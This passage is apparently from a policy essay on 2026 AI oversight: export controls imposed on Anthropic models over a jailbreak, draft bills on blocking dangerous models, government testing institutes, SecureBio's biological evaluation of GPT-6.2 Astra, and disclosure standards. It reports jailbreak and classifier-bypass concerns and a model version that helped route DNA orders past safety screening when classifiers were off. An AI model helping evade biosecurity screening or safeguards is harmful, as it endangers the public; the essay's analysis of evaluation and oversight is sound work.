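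In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks". When a member pressed him on whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, which tests AI models. S&P Global (2026) also reports that other agencies did not review the order, and that Kessler said no such review was required. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has regularly used such private letters to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly.

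The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, after Lutnick determined that appropriate safeguards were in place (the letter is quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later it lifted the remaining restrictions on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

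Anthropic also added a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but flagged harmless programming requests more often. In practice, the developer bore the burden of proof for those 18 days and had to satisfy officials who hadn't published a standard.

The episode also showed that there is no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attack would still require, and how easily others could learn the technique. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first measure. A shared scale could have given the two sides something specific to argue about, though companies would be helping to write a standard that officials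 might use against them.

### Making the government prove the danger

Anthropic seems to have changed its position on the government's power to block models during 2026. On 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter, it proposed that Congress require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and let the government block or delay those that pose catastrophic risks, as Quartz (2026) reported. After the letter, it still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process "grounded in technical facts". The draft bill it circulated in Congress that autumn would make it difficult for the government to block a model.

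Under that draft, which Politico published on 16 October, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

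The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would also have to consider the harm of blocking the model to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, notes that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

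"Imminent" may be the hardest condition to meet. A cyberattack tool that criminals are already using fits the word, but a biological threat is harder to describe as imminent because a novice might need months of help and nobody may know that the project exists. If a trial found that a model raised novices' chance of completing a set of harmless laboratory tasks from 5 to 25 per cent, the result would cross most of the thresholds companies have written. But it would not show that anyone was about to attack, so a judge might well refuse the order.

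There are good reasons to make the government prove its case. A developer can't prove an open-ended negative, so a law that required one would let officials block any capable model they disliked. The events of June suggest this danger is real. Courts also have to explain their decisions, and Lutnick's letter gave little explanation. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic is more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone.

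The objection is that the developer has the model, the test results and the staff who know how to elicit its abilities, while the government would have to build its case from outside. Dividing the burden of proof seems fairer. The developer would have to show that specific, bounded claims about its model are true, and a government that still wanted to block the model would have to explain which claim was false or which danger the claims did not cover.

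The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, is stricter about the people who check the evidence. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities partly motivated Trahan. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the bill's June draft would require developers, by the time they release each new model, to publish a report on their risk assessments and any third-party involvement, much as state laws already do.

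Both bills would have independent evaluators assess developers, but Anthropic's draft sets no standards for the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators would then compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, and the Commerce Department could not set stricter standards later. Anthropic has called the part about state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Hashim does think the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

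### What government institutes add

CAISI succeeded the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Like AISI, it tests models before release but cannot block their release. Both depend largely on developers giving them access.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set out a voluntary route for such access. Developers can let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they offer it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

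The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, but ten days later Anthropic needed a licence under export-control law. One person described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Kessler said in July that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the voluntary route. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Sharing is therefore voluntary, but a developer that declines to share its next model risks having the government limit that model's spread.

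Government testers may have secret intelligence about who is trying to build weapons, which would help them choose realistic threat models. They also have less reason than a paid evaluator to please the developer. But they may come under political pressure, and outsiders can't check classified results. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards that its export-control officials had found inadequate. A published assessment would show whether the two groups disagreed or were answering different questions.

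### SecureBio's three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

Private evaluators publish more. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra is a useful example because SecureBio gives the dates and describes the versions it tested.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | It sends OpenAI preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI provides updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
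| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary |

SecureBio tested several versions of the same underlying model: one with no biological safeguards, one with refusal training but no classifiers, and others with the product's full protections. This let SecureBio measure the model's ability separately from what ordinary users could get out of it. OpenAI suggested ways to elicit the model's full capability, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

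SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological ability. Besides the virology questions, it had the version without safeguards rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that described them. The model scored about 78 to 107 per cent across these tasks and sometimes beat the published results. It did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra at getting DNA orders past suppliers' safety screening.

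The most important finding was that, with the classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1 per cent of the requests in the screening test, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Users of the finished product would not have noticed, because the classifiers blocked every request. But OpenAI could switch the classifiers off for vetted customers, and others might get past them. In either case, refusal training would be the main protection left. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

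Eighteen days were enough to find this weakness and test the correction, and OpenAI could act on the finding because it came in the first week. A testing period of this length works well for comparing a model with its predecessors and checking whether each layer of safeguards works. SecureBio had a week with GPT-5.5 in April.

It is too short for a human trial, since the participants' work alone took eight weeks in the Active Site trial. It also can't show what someone could do after months of building tools around the model. The perfect score after the correction is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI knew which fault it had to fix. Even if the test had consisted of 100 independent requests, a perfect score would be consistent with the model complying with up to 3 per cent of similar ones, by the rule of three. Requests that OpenAI hadn't seen would have shown more clearly whether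 the correction worked in general.

The final report arrived on a Friday, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. If SecureBio had found something serious in its last few days of testing, OpenAI would have had to decide quickly whether to delay the launch, and SecureBio could not have delayed it itself.

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access may also hesitate to criticise it. SecureBio has published rules to limit this problem. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but it discloses the funding and never accepts money that depends on the results. It also promises to say publicly when its access was too limited to assess a model properly. These rules are sensible, but a developer can still choose another evaluator next time.

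### Comparable evidence and the risks of publishing it

Regulators and evaluators can compare models only if developers report their tests in similar ways. The STREAM standard, which McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts, includes a three-page template for these reports. It asks for the conditions for ruling a capability in or out, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, an example question and answer, the number of runs, and how participants in the human baseline were recruited. It also asks developers how long they had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone seriously disagreed with the interpretation.

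A report that followed the STREAM template would have given the reviewers in the dispute over Mythos 5.1's token budget much of the information they lacked. But STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could comply by fully describing a test that provides little evidence about the danger. A regulator would have to judge separately whether the test was worth running.

GovAI makes nine recommendations for biological risks under the EU AI Act. Among other things, it wants developers to report uplift in a standard format and link each capability threshold to a named response. It also wants them to evaluate the versions they give to vetted customers, because most published tests cover the ordinary product. Evaluating those versions matters more now that developers release the same model in two forms, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some of GovAI's proposals would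 need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

One objection to disclosure is that it can be dangerous. An attacker might learn from a detailed report which model is best at a particular task or which safeguard is weakest, and example questions about weapons could contain hazardous information. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and recommend that developers leave out sensitive details, show them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. SB 53 likewise allows developers to redact their documents to protect public safety, national security or trade secrets, but they must describe the kind of information removed and justify removing it.

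The objection to publishing test details is strong for the content of questions and for working methods, but much weaker for the number of attempts, the token budget, the baseline or the confidence interval. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning how many people took part in a trial, but readers can't judge the result without that number. Where a detail is dangerous to publish, readers have to rely on the third party's statement, and they can reasonably ask who paid that party, how much it saw and how long it had.
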